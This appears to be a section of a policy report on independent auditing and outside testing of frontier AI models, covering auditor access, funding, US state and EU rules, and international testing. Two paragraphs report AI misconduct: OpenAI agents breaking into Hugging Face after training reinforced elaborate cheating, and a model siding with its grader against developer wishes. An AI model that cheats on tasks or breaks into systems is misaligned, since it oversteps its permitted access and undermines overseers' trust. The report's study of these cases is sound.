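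Enclaves are less useful for testing most Chinese models, because these are open-weight and evaluators can run them on their own machines without showing the developers anything. They would help most with closed American models, which a Chinese institute can't now test without exposing its questions to the developer. But the institute would have to accept a certificate signed by Google, and an American company might refuse to run a Chinese institute's code. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, so the American government at least has an interest in such methods.

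### Auditors inside the company

An auditor with access to a company's records could discover a test that the company never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a developer's internal use of AI, security and decision-making as well as its finished models. They propose four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It requires more private information and covers the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither this level nor the third is feasible yet.

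Evaluators' access to models is of limited use to the public unless they have the right to publish their findings. Most evaluators work under confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues say developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Evaluators also depend on a company's goodwill for access to its next model, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism.

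METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much scope can matter. Its three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But according to MINT Research, the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI reported in its own analysis, published the same day, that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run used to make the model, and that training had then reinforced it. The outside review therefore didn't cover the most worrying part of the company's account. METR's findings about the incident are still useful, but they can't confirm OpenAI's explanation of it.

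Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants outsiders to examine training directly by testing intermediate versions of a model, inspecting the training data, and reviewing how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo studied an OpenAI training run that included no safety training. In one scenario, a late version of the model sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier version. Testing only the final model can't reveal such a change, or a warning sign that appeared and then vanished. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal.

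Developers can reasonably object that outsiders might leak training methods valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. Apollo suggests keeping the material on machines the developer controls and limiting how much data can leave them. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and security testers. The comparison is fair for most records, but less so for details that could save a rival months of research. Apollo's assessments would run alongside training, so they need not delay a release.

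Philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the money for independent evaluation today. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, where auditors, whose profession depends on a few large clients, left fraud unchecked. AVERI accepts no cash from leading AI companies or their executives, but it uses models from six companies, including Google DeepMind, for free. Brundage said AVERI received no compensation for testing Gemini. For auditing on a larger scale, he has raised the idea of a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

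Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund, initially paid for by founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body. Pooling the money would weaken the link between an auditor's favourable report and its next contract, but the link would remain if the same companies could decide which auditors the fund supports. The Frontier Model Forum endorses outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves a company free to decide that a particular test isn't appropriate. Payment by insurers might work better, because an insurer loses money when an auditor misses a serious risk.

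These bodies are also concentrated in two allied countries, the United States and Britain. All eight organisations that founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards, including METR, AVERI and RAND, are based there. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside test of a Chinese system before its release. Chinese rules on moving data abroad and American restrictions on sharing technology would both make it harder for these bodies to run one. Chinese companies may also see little difference between CAISI and a private American auditor, even though the auditor is independent of CAISI.

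If only American companies undergo audits, they alone bear the cost, and a developer worried about China could use this to argue against auditing. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that partial participation can put responsible developers at a disadvantage, but reply that a credible audit also helps win over governments, insurers and regulated industries. This argument is more persuasive for developers that sell to banks than for those that release free models.

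### What the law requires

Illinois has gone further than any other American state by requiring an independent audit of large AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it was the first state to do so, and the third to pass a safety law for these developers, after California and New York. Europe's most specific rules are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

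| Rule | In force | Outside evaluation | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Required for the most capable models, with exceptions | Summaries where needed to reduce risk; full reports go to the EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Not required | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, and how far outsiders took part |
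| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Not required | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Annual independent audit | The above, plus a summary of the audit |

California's rule makes it harder for developers to hide bad news by staying silent, as managers do in Dye's theory. A large developer that releases a new model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, so readers know that it has something to report. It must also say how far outside evaluators took part, even if none did. But the developer writes the summary itself, so it can still describe a poor result vaguely.

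The European code comes closest to requiring an independent test of the model itself. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe. The first exception could matter a good deal, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on such evaluations. The code also doesn't specify exactly how much access an evaluator should get. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Those that offer powerful models in Europe must still comply with the AI Act, but they can show this in another way.

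In the Illinois audit, by contrast, auditors will check whether a company followed its own published safety framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. A competent auditor should notice if a company promised ten tests and ran eight, but a company that promised very little will pass easily. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all loosened parts of their safety policies in 2026, and the audit gives companies another reason to promise little.

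Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions detailed requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. The company still hires the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of revenue. The embarrassment of a bad audit may be a stronger deterrent if the public summary makes the findings clear.

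A draft federal bill by members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, described in Transformer, would have CAISI license and oversee private auditors. Leading developers would have to employ one but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also authorise $100 million for CAISI, which has about $15 million this year. It lost most Democrats' support over a clause overriding state laws, and its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately. Licensing could keep out auditors who approve everything. It would also give CAISI, whose job includes comparing American AI with that of adversaries, power over who may audit American companies.

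### Testing across borders

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 was more credible than an assessment by either government alone would have been, because each could catch the other's mistakes. The two governments' institutes have a standing agreement to share research and tests. But the countries are close allies, so matching findings from their institutes would not reassure a reader in Beijing who distrusted both.

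The members of the International Network are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. China is not a member. In July 2025, the network's members announced a joint exercise in testing AI agents. Brundage and colleagues' list of the members involved includes all of them except the United States.

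The network's July 2026 guide is sensible but narrow. It covers automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it leaves for later tests of safeguards, of agents and of how models tend to behave. Those types of test produced the most worrying findings about Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which were that the models could attack simulated networks and seldom refused to try.

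Members have not settled what to publish either. According to AISI's summary, Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency, except for hazardous data and methods of defeating safeguards. Participants at a meeting of the network still treated what to share as an open question. Taxpayers fund this work, so the institutes don't depend on AI companies for money, but governments can withhold results, as American officials did when they told CAISI to pause its reports. A joint project makes it harder for one government to quietly suppress a finding, but it may also give each government a veto over publication.

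American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but the two governments do not seem to have published a joint test of any model. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could start by each running the same public benchmarks on one American and one Chinese open-weight model, then publishing their scores and settings together. Neither would need access from a developer or have to reveal a secret test. If the scores differed, the two institutions could look for a fault like the one that initially gave GLM-5.3 a score of 3.8 percent in Japan. Cyber and biological tests would be much harder to share, because the techniques that get a model's best performance could also help an attacker.

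On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The United Nations has an advantage over the network because both the United States and China are members. But both would have to agree to any inspection of their companies, and neither has an obvious reason to do so quickly. The scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025 reviews existing research and does not test models, so the oversight Guterres wants would need new staff, money and rights of access.

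The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, asks for less. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. OpenAI and Anthropic already worked with outside testers before signing, so the promise will have the most effect if developers that have never allowed outside testing adopt it.
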